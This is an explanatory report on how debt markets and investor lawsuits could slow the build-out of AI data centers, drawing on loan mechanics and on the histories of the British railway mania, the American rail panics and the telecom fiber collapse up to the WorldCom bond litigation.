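# Debt markets and investor lawsuits as limits on the growth of AI computing

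## How borrowed money pays for data centers, and how lenders can slow them

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, with power supply and cooling, where companies train and run AI models. Its computing capacity is called compute. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as these buildings, chips and power equipment. Bloomberg estimates that AI capex rose from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP (cited in Fortune, 2026).

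Until recently the biggest builders paid for most of their data centers with cash from their operations, but that cash has not kept up with their spending. Capex at the five largest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year and operating cash about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI points out that if these trends continue, free cash flow (operating cash minus capex) will fall to zero or below. The Decoder put the date at around the third quarter of 2026. Companies can fill the gap by drawing down reserves or selling new shares, but they are increasingly borrowing, which gives lenders some influence over how fast they build.

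### What the money buys

A loan should end before the thing it paid for is worthless, so lenders have to consider that the parts of a data center wear out at very different speeds. Land does not wear out. In its accounts for 2025, Amazon (2026) spreads the cost of buildings over up to 40 years, heavy equipment over 10 to 13, and servers and networking gear over five or six. Amazon has revised its estimate for servers, raising it from five years to six at the start of 2024, then cutting it back to five for some servers a year later.

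Other estimates differ. The rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), estimates that the main computing equipment lasts four to six years. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years but notes that some expect as little as three. Fortune cites the observation that steel mills and rail tracks, by comparison, depreciated over 40 to 45 years. A lender who seizes a data center in its sixth year may get a sound building and a working grid connection but obsolete chips.

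The chips are also the larger part of the cost. By Cleary Gottlieb's estimate, each megawatt of capacity costs between $8 million and $14 million if the developer builds only the shell. Servers and chips bring the total to between $21 million and $31 million. At those rates, a 100-megawatt site would cost $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion, more than half of it for equipment. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses a rule of thumb that gives equipment a larger share, with a quarter of the cost going to the structure and three quarters to computing equipment. The brokerage Bernstein, whose estimates appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assigns close to a third of total spending to mechanical and electrical systems, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers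 and 4% for backup power. The published splits probably differ in part because some count these power and cooling systems with the building and some do not.

Cleary Gottlieb judged in September 2026 that electricity, not capital, was the main constraint on new data centers. Where that is true, a slow loan barely delays a project, which would have been waiting for a grid connection anyway. But the two constraints can also compound. A late power connection delays completion, which can let the tenant terminate its lease, and lenders usually rely on that lease when they agree to the loan.

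### Who builds, and who pays the rent

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data center owners: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. They build their own data centers and also rent others. By Moody's count, the five companies had committed to $969 billion in future lease payments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun.

Developers own many of the buildings that hyperscalers and others rent. Some provide only a powered shell, a finished building with electricity and cooling where the tenant installs its own chips. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining came to this business from cryptocurrency mining, with sites and grid connections they could put to better use. A developer that provides only the shell carries little direct risk from aging chips, though it can still lose a tenant to a newer building.

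Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on outside finance. Their customers include AI labs, which develop the models and also rent from hyperscalers. The labs need huge amounts of compute but have little of the financial history that lenders like to see. According to Dong (董) in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese-language article relaying work by the news site The Information, Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion for the previous year and commitments of more than $500 billion for computing and infrastructure.

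A lab may pay a neocloud for computing time, the neocloud pays a developer rent, and the developer uses the rent to pay its lenders. If the lab cuts its order, the shortfall passes down the chain to the lenders. Lenders therefore ask who is ultimately responsible for the rent, which Cleary Gottlieb treats as the central question in almost every deal. They most prefer a hyperscaler with a long lease. With a weaker tenant, they look for a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay the rent or the debt if the tenant or borrower does not. Without a backstop, they must work out how much somebody else would pay for the building. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt.

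### The lender's vocabulary

A bond is a debt that investors can trade. A company that sells a $1,000 bond with 6% interest pays the holder $60 a year and repays the $1,000 when the bond comes due. Investors who want a return above 6% can offer less than the $1,000 face value. In September 2026 CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, according to Dong. It received about $2.27 billion but owes $2.3 billion, and it pays 7.875% annual interest on the larger amount.

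A loan comes from a bank or a small group of lenders who negotiate directly with the borrower. Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average private credit loan to an AI-related company was $169 million, compared with $90 million in other sectors. Private credit lenders will take on awkward construction risks and tailor the contract to them, but White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* estimates that their loans typically cost 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan. That adds $15 million to $20 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

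Maturity is the date when the remaining debt is due. The private credit loans in the BIS paper ran for 4.7 years on average. Hyperscalers can usually borrow for longer; they sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A borrower with a five-year loan on a building that takes 20 years to pay for itself will need another loan in year five. Refinancing risk is the risk that this new loan will be expensive or unavailable. Amortization, which means repaying the principal in installments, reduces this risk but takes more cash out of the project early on.

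A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. On Moody's scale, Aaa is the top grade, and ratings of Baa3 or higher are investment grade, the safer category. Bonds rated below Baa3 are called high yield, or junk. The cutoff matters because many investors have rules limiting how much junk they may hold, whatever interest it pays. In February 2026 Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, Alphabet Aa2, Meta Aa3, Amazon A1 and Oracle Baa2 with a negative outlook. Oracle was two steps above junk, so the companies known as hyperscalers differ considerably in credit strength.

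The spread is the extra yearly interest that a borrower pays over government bonds, which lenders count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the government pays 4% and a developer pays 6.5%, the spread is 250 basis points. (Loans often use a bank lending rate as the benchmark instead; the private credit loans to AI companies in the BIS paper cost 6.2 percentage points above one.)

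Covenants are conditions in a loan contract. One might require a project's income to stay at least 1.3 times its debt payments, and let the lender step in if it falls lower. White & Case describes ongoing financial tests like this as typical of infrastructure loans, while property loans more often contain a cash-flow sweep, which sends spare rent to the lender before the owner can take it. Data center loans now combine features of both. Covenants can also cover non-financial matters. Citing a Bloomberg story, Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan added US chip-export terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the investment firm Bain.

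### Price, quantity and terms

Lenders slow building most visibly by charging more, which makes some projects no longer worth doing. By November 2026 the spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 50 basis points since January, compared with about 20 for strong industrial companies with no tie to AI, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). On a $10 billion bond issue, an extra half a point adds $50 million a year in interest, which is a large sum, but a hyperscaler that badly wants the capacity will pay it.

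Lenders can also limit the quantity of debt, so that a borrower cannot raise the sum at any interest rate both sides would accept. One reason lenders refuse, even at a higher rate, is that they limit how much they hold of any one company or industry. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that "debt investors' books have become full". Another reason is that a higher rate makes default more likely, and past some point the added losses exceed the added interest. A lender who raises the rate from 7% to 11% earns an extra $4 a year on each $100 lent. If a default costs half the principal, that covers roughly eight additional defaults per hundred loans each year.

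Both the price and the amount investors could lend limited a November 2026 debt sale by QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone backs. QTS wanted to borrow about $800 million and settled for about $300 million (The Business Times, *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*, 2026). Some investors disliked the price, and some had already lent QTS as much as they could. Blackstone could have offered more interest but was reluctant, because a higher rate might have become the reference point for its other borrowing. The $100 million that QTS placed with investors for seven years paid 2.45 percentage points over benchmarks, and the rest was to come as a five-year bank loan. The $500 million shortfall does not represent canceled construction, because QTS had meant to use the money to replace older bank debt, which could stay in place.

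A company refused in one debt market may still be able to borrow in another. Reuters reported that Nebius explored a high-yield bond in September and dropped the idea in October. That same month, Nebius took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

Lenders can also slow construction through loan terms, which get less attention than interest rates and probably deserve more. For example, a lender can ask for more equity, meaning more of the owner's own money in the project. A developer with $100 million to invest can build $500 million worth of data centers if lenders cover 80% of the cost, but only $250 million worth if they cover 60%, even at the same interest rate.

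Lenders can also demand faster repayment or a stronger tenant. CleanSpark had to promise repayment in installments on top of its discount, even though its building was for Meta, an investment-grade company. The Information described these as big concessions in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. A $5 billion debt offering for a project in Norway with Anthropic's backing carried high interest and a credit-rating provision (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026, *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*). If a developer's only willing tenant is an unrated neocloud, a demand for a stronger tenant may amount to a refusal to lend.

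### What dearer money does to the yearly bill

How much does price matter by itself? Suppose a company spends $100 and must recover it, with a return for whoever supplied the money, in equal yearly payments. If the cost of capital is r and the payments run for n years, each payment is

100 × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The cost of capital here is a blend of the interest rate lenders charge and the return shareholders expect. A rise from 7% to 11% would severely tighten financing.

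| What the $100 buys | Yearly cost at 7% | Yearly cost at 11% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid over 5 years | $24.4 | $27.1 | 11% |
| A building, repaid over 20 years | $9.4 | $12.6 | 33% |

Higher interest rates raise the cost of financing chips less because most of each payment is principal. The company has to repay the $100 within five years whatever the rate, so interest has little time to accumulate. Over 20 years, interest makes up a much larger share of the payments.

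With three quarters of the money in equipment and a quarter in the building, the combined bill rises from $20.7 to $23.4, or about 13%. With an even split, it rises about 17%. The full cost of running the site rises by a smaller percentage because it also includes electricity, staff and maintenance, which do not depend much on interest rates. The strongest borrowers have faced increases far smaller than four points. Hyperscalers' spreads had added about half a point by November 2026, and an increase of that size would raise the yearly cost of chips by 1.3%.

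For a buyer of chips, even the severe squeeze works like an 11% increase in the price of the hardware. A company that expects compute to be scarce will still buy. Dong quotes Connor Minnaar, a bond portfolio manager at Manulife, who similarly says that many companies are racing to get capacity running and that the cost of finance comes second. At the time of that article, around the end of September 2026, no major deal had been withdrawn, and developers were accepting the higher costs.

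Higher borrowing costs hurt developers more, since they own the long-lived parts and often collect a rent fixed by contract. Dong gives the example of a project that needs a 12% return. As its borrowing cost approaches 12%, nothing is left for the owner, so the cost of borrowing can be enough to stop the project.

If the lender leaves the rate at 7% but shortens the schedule, yearly payments rise sharply. Each $100 borrowed for chips takes $38.1 a year to repay over three years, 56% more than over five. Each $100 borrowed for a building takes $14.2 a year over ten years, 51% more than over 20. This is not quite the same kind of cost as higher interest, since the borrower owns the asset free of debt sooner, but it takes more cash in the early years, which a young company may not have. If the chips last only three years, the increase is a full cost. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt hyperscaler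 site, which uses the same method, puts the yearly cost at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. A lender's doubts about chip life can therefore hurt a borrower more than a higher interest rate. Higher rates alone slow chip purchases little. The larger threat to the pace of building is that lenders refuse to lend or set stricter terms.

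Unlike lenders, investors who sue act after they have lost money. Their lawsuits can make a company pay damages and disclose more about its plans and debts. Lawsuits can also affect later construction, partly because underwriters, the banks that sell new securities, may become more cautious about what they sell if they fear being sued.

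## Railways, 1840s to 1890s: what happened to construction when credit failed

Railway companies spent heavily for years before a line opened, so they depended on outside money, as many AI builders now do. That money ran short several times in the nineteenth century, and records of spending and miles built show how soon and how much construction slowed each time.

### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

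A British company that wanted to build a railway needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, 2010). The country had only about 2,000 miles in service when the boom began.

Buyers of railway shares signed a contract, paid a deposit of about 10% and owed the rest, which the directors collected in installments, known as calls, as the work went on. A company could sue a shareholder who ignored a call, or seize the shares. Loans played a smaller part. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024), a company with £600,000 of share capital could usually borrow up to another £200,000, and only after it had raised half the share money.

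Railway companies called on shareholders to pay for hundreds of projects at about the same time. Railway spending rose from £5.0 million in 1844 to £43.9 million in 1847, when it made up half of all investment in Britain and 7.3% of GDP. (AI capex in 2026 is about 2%.) Shareholders had to pay even as their shares fell, and many observers blamed the fall on the calls. In the autumn of 1847 Britain had a banking panic, which contemporaries attributed partly to the railways' demand for money. The government ended it by telling the Bank of England to exceed its legal limits and supply cash to the market.

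Railway construction continued after credit failed. Spending fell by a quarter in 1848, but companies opened 1,400 miles of line that year, more than in any other year of the decade. Shareholders had already contracted to pay, and a company that had spent heavily on a line preferred to finish it for a small return rather than abandon it. Parliament's approvals of new lines fell much faster, to just eight miles in 1850. By 1852 construction spending had fallen to £9.7 million, 78% below its peak, and it stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year for the rest of the decade. By 1852 companies had built about 54% of the roughly 9,800 miles that Parliament approved from 1844 to 1848.

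The railway companies kept their track, though established companies bought or leased many of the others. Ordinary shareholders took the loss. Construction had cost about 50% more than planned, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. Share prices fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Ordinary shares paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850, when investors had hoped for 10%. Railway bonds and preference shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares, paid about 5% with almost no defaults, because ordinary shareholders had invested so much money that would absorb losses first.

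### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko calls the Railway Mania a collective hallucination. He argues that the railways as a whole could never have found enough traffic to pay the returns investors expected, and that investors had the information to see this by mid-1846. Dionysius Lardner explained the problem in a widely read survey that October. By a rough calculation from Odlyzko's figures, the railways would have needed revenue of about £54 million a year to earn 10% on the £269 million invested by 1852, assuming running costs took half of revenue, but they took in only £15 million.

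*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, by the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner, examines extensive investor records and finds very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors, which counts against the idea that they cheated the public. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors were rational but short-sighted. They acted sensibly on their forecasts of dividend changes, but those forecasts were accurate only for the short term.

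Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, used a daily share index for 1843 to 1850 to test one rational explanation for the rise and fall in prices, and found little evidence for it. The explanation is that once a technology is big enough to affect the whole economy, investors can no longer avoid its risk by diversifying, so they may pay less for its shares even while it succeeds.

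The two sides are closer than they sound, since neither thinks investors foresaw the poor profits of 1850. Experience is also weak protection against a mistake that everyone shares, and the shareholders included Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. They also had a reason to hold on, because an earlier railway boom in the 1830s had seemed to collapse and then rewarded its investors well. Odlyzko (2023), in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, puts that boom at 12% of GDP, against 30% for the Mania. Odlyzko thinks the memory of it misled people in the 1840s, though it also makes their persistence easier to excuse.

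For a lender, a good short-term forecast is enough if the borrower can repay within that time. British railways in the 1860s could not.

### 1866: debts that lenders would not renew

After the Mania, investors largely avoided ordinary railway shares but still trusted railway debt. Companies borrowed through debentures, bonds that usually ran for three, five or seven years, about as long as private credit loans to AI companies do now. No railway could repay its construction costs out of fares that quickly, so companies relied on bondholders to renew or on new lenders to replace them. By 1865 railways had £97.8 million of these bonds outstanding, up from £55.5 million in 1850.

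On May 10, 1866, Overend Gurney, one of the largest bill brokers in London, stopped payments. Bill brokers dealt in short-term business debts, but Overend Gurney had also moved into longer-term lending with very poor standards, according to the Bank of England's *The demise of Overend Gurney* (2016). The Bank had refused to help the day before because it judged the firm insolvent. Peto and Betts, a large railway contractor, suspended payments on May 11.

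The London, Chatham and Dover Railway failed in the summer of 1866. Its chairman announced in August that it could not get new loans to replace about £400,000 of debentures that had fallen due in July, or even pay the half-year's interest on the rest (notice reprinted in The Spectator, 1966). *The London, Chatham, and Dover Railway*, The Spectator's leader at the time, put the company's liabilities at £5 million to £10 million, so the maturing debt was at most 8% of what it owed. The railway was already in poor shape and had long since stopped paying dividends, but the July maturity determined when it failed.

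By early 1867 even the leading railways could not renew their loans. That March, an MP asked the chancellor in Parliament about the companies' "serious financial embarrassments" and linked them to a recent court decision on the validity of debentures (Hansard). The government had stepped in to stop the 1866 panic, but it refused to rescue the railways. Odlyzko attributes the difference to the railways' losses falling on a wide investing public instead of a few key institutions, and to the fact that debenture holders, unlike bank depositors, could not all demand their money on the same day.

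Investors also learned how much debt the companies had hidden. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, one of the most respected in the country, had kept about £500,000 of bank borrowing out of its accounts by taking out one- or two-day loans whenever it drew up its half-yearly balance. Its directors had also committed it to provide £1.36 million for three supposedly independent lines, although shareholders had approved only £595,000. It escaped bankruptcy by suspending dividends on ordinary shares and selling new ones at a 55% discount.

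Official figures put railway investment at about £30 million in 1865 and about a quarter of that in 1869. They leave out some of the more unconventional borrowing, so the true peak may have been higher. Track construction fell more slowly. The network grew by about 570 miles a year from 1860 to 1865 and still grew by 430 a year from 1867 to 1870, presumably because companies were finishing lines they had begun. Investment recovered fairly soon. Railways added about £22 million a year to their capital from 1870 to 1875, roughly the rate of the early 1860s.

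Ownership mostly stayed the same. Courts held that debenture holders had a claim on a railway's income after running costs but could not seize its assets or make it sell surplus land. Stronger neighbors bought some weak lines cheaply. In 1866, the Great Southern and Western paid £310,000 for Ireland's Cork and Youghal Railway, which had nominally cost £926,000.

The lasting change was in how railways borrowed. Long-term debenture stock rose from about 12% of their debenture debt in 1865 to 75% in 1875, which left far less debt to renew in any one year.

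### The American panics of 1873 and 1893

American railroads relied more on debt than British ones did, and large parts of the industry went bankrupt several times. In the early 1870s the banking house Jay Cooke & Company was selling bonds for the Northern Pacific, a planned line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific, and lending the railroad money while sales lagged. The bank failed on September 18, 1873, and a general panic followed.

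Railroad building peaked at 7,379 miles in 1871, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. It fell to 4,097 miles in 1873 and 1,711 in 1875, 77% below the peak. Builders again added more miles than in 1873 in 1879, and exceeded the 1871 peak in 1881.

That decline began before Cooke failed. Companies laid 1,587 miles of track in the first half of 1873, 46% less than a year earlier, according to FRED's quarterly series *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*. Bond buyers were probably already scarce, which would have hurt both the railroads and Cooke. Anyone who waited for a famous bankruptcy before cutting a forecast would have been more than six months late.

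The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875. Its bondholders exchanged their bonds for preferred shares, and the company did not complete its line until 1883. The panic delayed construction across the country, but the US Census Bureau still counted 41,454 miles completed in the 1870s, about twice as many as in any earlier decade.

The panic of 1893 put far more track under court control. In a receivership, a court appoints someone to run a company while it settles with its creditors, so the trains keep running. By December 1893, railroads in receivership accounted for 24% of the country's mileage and 22% of the industry's stocks and bonds, according to the business journal Bradstreet's. Companies with about a third of the mileage went through bankruptcy between 1893 and 1897, according to EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*. Their lines earned too little to cover the fixed interest they owed, and prices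 in general were falling.

Builders added roughly 7,600 miles a year in the 1880s and 3,000 a year in the 1890s, and they never regained the earlier pace. The Panic of 1893 explains only part of the slowdown, since construction had peaked in 1887 and much of the country already had railroads.

Managers sometimes stayed in charge of a bankrupt railroad. Historians had thought the Wabash railroad case of 1884 was the first in which a court let managers start a receivership and largely control it. *The People's Welfare and the Origins of Corporate Reorganization* (Hansen, 2011) found that judges had let managers start receiverships for decades before that. In the 1890s, many bondholders accepted lower interest or took shares in the reorganized company, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan gained control of several large railroad systems.

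### Why construction fell sooner in America

The yearly figures for 1847 and 1873 differ most in their timing.

| Year | British railway spending (£ million), panic of 1847 | British miles opened, panic of 1847 | US miles built, panic of 1873 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 13.1 | 293 | 7,379 |
| One year before | 30.0 | 595 | 5,870 |
| Panic year | 43.9 | 909 | 4,097 |
| One year after | 33.1 | 1,400 | 2,117 |
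| Two years after | 24.8 | 687 | 1,711 |
| Three years after | 13.1 | 589 | 2,712 |
| Four years after | 9.9 | 269 | 2,274 |
| Five years after | 9.7 | 446 | 2,665 |
| Six years after | 10.2 | 303 | 4,809 |

British railway spending took three years to fall by 70%, and openings of new lines rose for a year after the panic, while American construction halved within a year. The most likely reason is that British shareholders had promised their money in advance, while American railroads had to keep finding buyers for new bonds.

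AI developers use both kinds of funding. A developer that draws on a signed loan as work proceeds is in roughly the British position, although the lender can often refuse further advances if the developer breaks a covenant. A company that must sell new bonds for each phase is closer to the American position. Data centers take less time to build than most railways did, so money promised before a credit squeeze would run out sooner.

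### Track lasts for decades and chips do not

Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, interviewed Odlyzko as well as William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of bubbles. They took a less favourable view of the Mania than the familiar one, that investors lost money but Britain got its railways. Part of the network was waste. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, cites work by Mark Casson, who designed an alternative network that would have given Britain equivalent service on the eve of the First World War with 25% to 35% less mileage and cost.

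Still, the track remained usable when traffic grew. British railways earned £2,499 per mile in 1845 and £1,833 in 1848, and did not regain the 1845 level until 1856. An owner of AI chips cannot wait eleven years for demand to catch up, because the chips will be obsolete by then.

A long halt in lending would also do more damage to compute than it did to railways. British mileage rose every year after 1847 because the old lines stayed open. If chips last five years, an owner whose chips are evenly spread in age has to replace a fifth of them each year to keep the fleet the same size, so a halt in purchases would eventually shrink it. The decline would take a while to appear because AI fleets have grown so fast that most of their chips are fairly new.

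Data center projects are also easier to cut short than railways. A half-built railway might not reach any town worth serving, so companies had a strong reason to finish. A data center developer that runs short of money can complete one hall, leave the next empty and order fewer chips, so construction might fall faster than it did in 1848. A stronger company could later buy the buildings and grid connections at a discount, as the Great Southern and Western did with the line to Youghal, and install newer equipment.

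## Telecom fiber, 1996 to 2005: borrowing, collapse and lawsuits

In the late 1990s carriers, the companies that run telephone and internet networks, borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as light. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. As with the railways, the networks kept running after many of their owners went bankrupt. Investors sued the banks that had sold the carriers' bonds. The record of the largest case, over the carrier WorldCom, is detailed enough to check whether lawsuits slowed construction.

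### Why carriers built too much

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged competition in local and long-distance telephone service. Regional companies and long-distance carriers moved into each other's markets, as federal judge Denise Cote described in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004). Many laid fiber along the same routes. A consultant told Gerena, who covered the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington, D.C., was digging next to what another had laid a month before. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

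At a Senate hearing in July 2002, senators disagreed about how far the Act was to blame for the industry's collapse. John McCain cited a newspaper report that the Act's flawed vision had led to more than $2 trillion of investment, much of it squandered (Senate Commerce Committee, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006). Ernest Hollings, who had helped write the Act, put more of the blame on fraud. In a written statement with the same title (2002), Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, described companies around the world building nearly identical networks. An American law cannot explain why carriers in other countries did this, so the Act was probably only part of the cause.

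Carriers also relied on a false claim, repeated by people in the industry, that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic more than twelvefold in a year. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, put the actual growth rate at about 100% a year, so traffic was roughly doubling each year.

The claim had some basis, since traffic did double every three or four months for a time in 1995 and 1996. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) traced how the claim spread afterwards. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a paper crediting the 100-day estimate to UUNET, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. The department had taken the estimate from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But Odlyzko pointed out in a second message that O'Dell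 and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the growth of UUNET's own capacity, not of traffic across the whole internet.

Outsiders could not easily check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that nobody had good public data after the US government retired its own network in 1995, and that the true growth rate took five years to emerge. Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts sooner. CAIDA calculated that traffic doubling every 90 days for six years would grow by a factor of 16 million, compared with 64 if it doubled once a year. The larger increase was impossible when most people still used slow modems for about an hour a day.

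New equipment made the mistake much more expensive, because carriers could now multiply a cable's capacity without digging again. They did this by sending many colors of light down one strand of glass, each carrying its own stream of data. Powell cited estimates that capacity had grown 500-fold.

If a network is full when construction starts and its capacity then grows 500-fold, traffic must double about nine times to fill it. That takes about two and a half years if traffic doubles every 100 days, but about nine years if it doubles every year. After four years of yearly doubling, traffic has grown 16-fold and uses about 3% of the capacity. This is a rough estimate, and it counts all the traffic the fiber could carry with the newest equipment at each end as capacity, but it fits McCain's description of huge networks that "now sit in the ground untapped".

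By some estimates, Powell said, the industry owed nearly $1 trillion by mid-2002.

### Junk bonds and loans from suppliers

A new carrier had to build a network before it could charge customers to use it. It had no profits to support a bank loan, so it typically sold high-yield bonds. A common kind was the discount bond, which pays no cash interest for the first several years and adds the interest to the debt instead. This gave the carrier time to build, but its debt grew whether or not it found customers. At 11% interest, a carrier that raised $100 million this way would owe about $169 million after five years.

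Equipment makers also lent carriers the money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent was the world's largest telecom equipment company in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion and net income of $4.8 billion, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Its commitments to finance customers more than doubled in the year to September 1999 and reached $7.2 billion by March 2000, according to Lehman Brothers figures published in CFO magazine. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that they grew to more than $8 billion before Lucent cut them back. Its competitors did the same on a smaller scale. The venture investor Tunguz lists $3.1 billion in vendor financing for Nortel and $2.4 billion for Cisco. Peterson, in *Vendor finance*, counted industrial companies among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom.

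Suppose Lucent lends a new carrier $100 million and the carrier spends it on Lucent switches. Lucent can report a $100 million sale almost at once, but it gets the cash only if the carrier finds enough subscribers or another lender. In the meantime, the sale looks like evidence of demand. If the carrier fails, Lucent loses the loan, as a bank would, and also a customer. Investors could not easily see the size of this risk because US accounting rules, as CFO magazine noted, required little disclosure of it.

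Vendor financing could also stop abruptly. Lucent had agreed to provide $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless broadband carrier. In April 2001 Winstar filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that Lucent had broken part of the agreement and forced Winstar to fail. Lucent denied wrongdoing. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* attributed the dispute to vague contracts. A borrower usually had to reach milestones to keep drawing on the loan, and the two sides could disagree about whether it had reached them.

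Lucent set aside $2.2 billion in fiscal 2001 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002 for bad debts and customer financing. Its net losses for the two years came to $28 billion, and write-downs and the costs of shrinking the company accounted for much more of that than these provisions did. Lucent could have survived the bad loans, but it was hurt more when customers stopped ordering, including customers who had only been able to order because Lucent lent them money.

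### The collapse, 2000 to 2002

Investors who had lost money in the dot-com crash began to demand returns from carriers, according to Powell. New carriers were the most exposed because they needed repeated funding to finish their networks. To raise revenue, carriers cut prices and tried to take customers from each other, which reduced revenue for the whole industry. Some of those customers were internet start-ups that were going bankrupt.

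Some telecom companies could still sell bonds after others had failed. In May 2001, a month after Winstar's bankruptcy, WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds, then the largest public debt offering in American history. Little of the money was for new construction. WorldCom's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told the banks that half of it would repay short-term borrowing, retire other debt and cover part of a cash shortfall. According to the script for the sales presentation, WorldCom's capital spending had already peaked. The volume of bond sales was therefore a very poor guide to the pace of construction at the time.

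Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed on July 21, in what Government Technology called the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history. Powell counted 23 carrier bankruptcies from November 2001 through July 2002. By Hollings's figures, the industry lost 317,777 jobs in 2001 and another 165,840 in the first half of 2002.

Lucent's sales are a rough measure of how fast carriers cut their spending. Its revenue fell 42%, from $21.3 billion in the year to September 2001 to $12.3 billion the following year, according to CRN's *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002). Spending was still falling at the end of that year, when Lucent's revenue over the last three months was 22.8% lower than in the previous three. By fiscal 2006 its revenue was $8.8 billion, less than a quarter of the 1999 figure, although the company had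 also spun off several businesses.

Carriers' own capex figures are less reliable than they look. WorldCom reported capex of $2.235 billion for the first quarter of 2001, but an internal report showed $1.691 billion. Most of the difference came from the fraud that later caused the company's collapse.

### The WorldCom bonds

WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. These payments, called line costs, made up about half its expenses. In April 2001 executives began recording some of them as capital expenditure. A company deducts an ordinary expense from profit immediately but can spread the cost of a long-lived asset over many years, so the change made WorldCom look more profitable. It reclassified $771 million of line costs for the first quarter of 2001.

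WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the scheme in May 2002, after a manager used the unfamiliar phrase "prepaid capacity" to explain a gap between two schedules. On June 25 the company announced that it had misrecorded more than $3.8 billion. Its final corrections totaled about $76 billion and turned a net worth of about $50 billion into a deficit of about $20 billion.

Investors sued over two WorldCom bond offerings, one of about $5 billion in May 2000 and one of $11.9 billion a year later. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, and J.P. Morgan led both. WorldCom executives had hidden the fraud from the banks and apparently from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, but the investors argued that the banks had barely checked the company's finances.

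According to Cote's account of the weeks before the 2001 bond sale, Bank of America, J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank each lowered their internal ratings of WorldCom's credit in February. WorldCom then told banks that they could help sell the bonds only if they also joined a new credit line, and it promised a leading role to any bank that committed at least $800 million. J.P. Morgan joined, and by May 22 it had secretly bought $150 million of protection against a WorldCom default through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Bank of America planned to reduce its exposure in a similar way. It had calculated that a leading role would earn it about $2 million to $3 million, which was 20% to 25% of a fee of $10 million to $12.5 million.

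To investigate WorldCom before the sale, the banks mainly read minutes and public filings and held a few telephone calls with the company and Andersen. Two people working on the sale noticed that a letter from Andersen omitted a standard assurance about WorldCom's accounts. A Salomon banker agreed that this was important but advised against getting "too vocal", because WorldCom was "a bear to deal with on that subject".

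### The "red flags" ruling and the settlements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes underwriters liable for false statements in a registered offering's documents unless they can show that they took proper care. The banks argued that they were entitled to rely on figures that Andersen had audited. On December 15, 2004, Cote ruled that they could not do so blindly. An underwriter must investigate any red flag, meaning anything that would make a prudent person doubt the audited figures.

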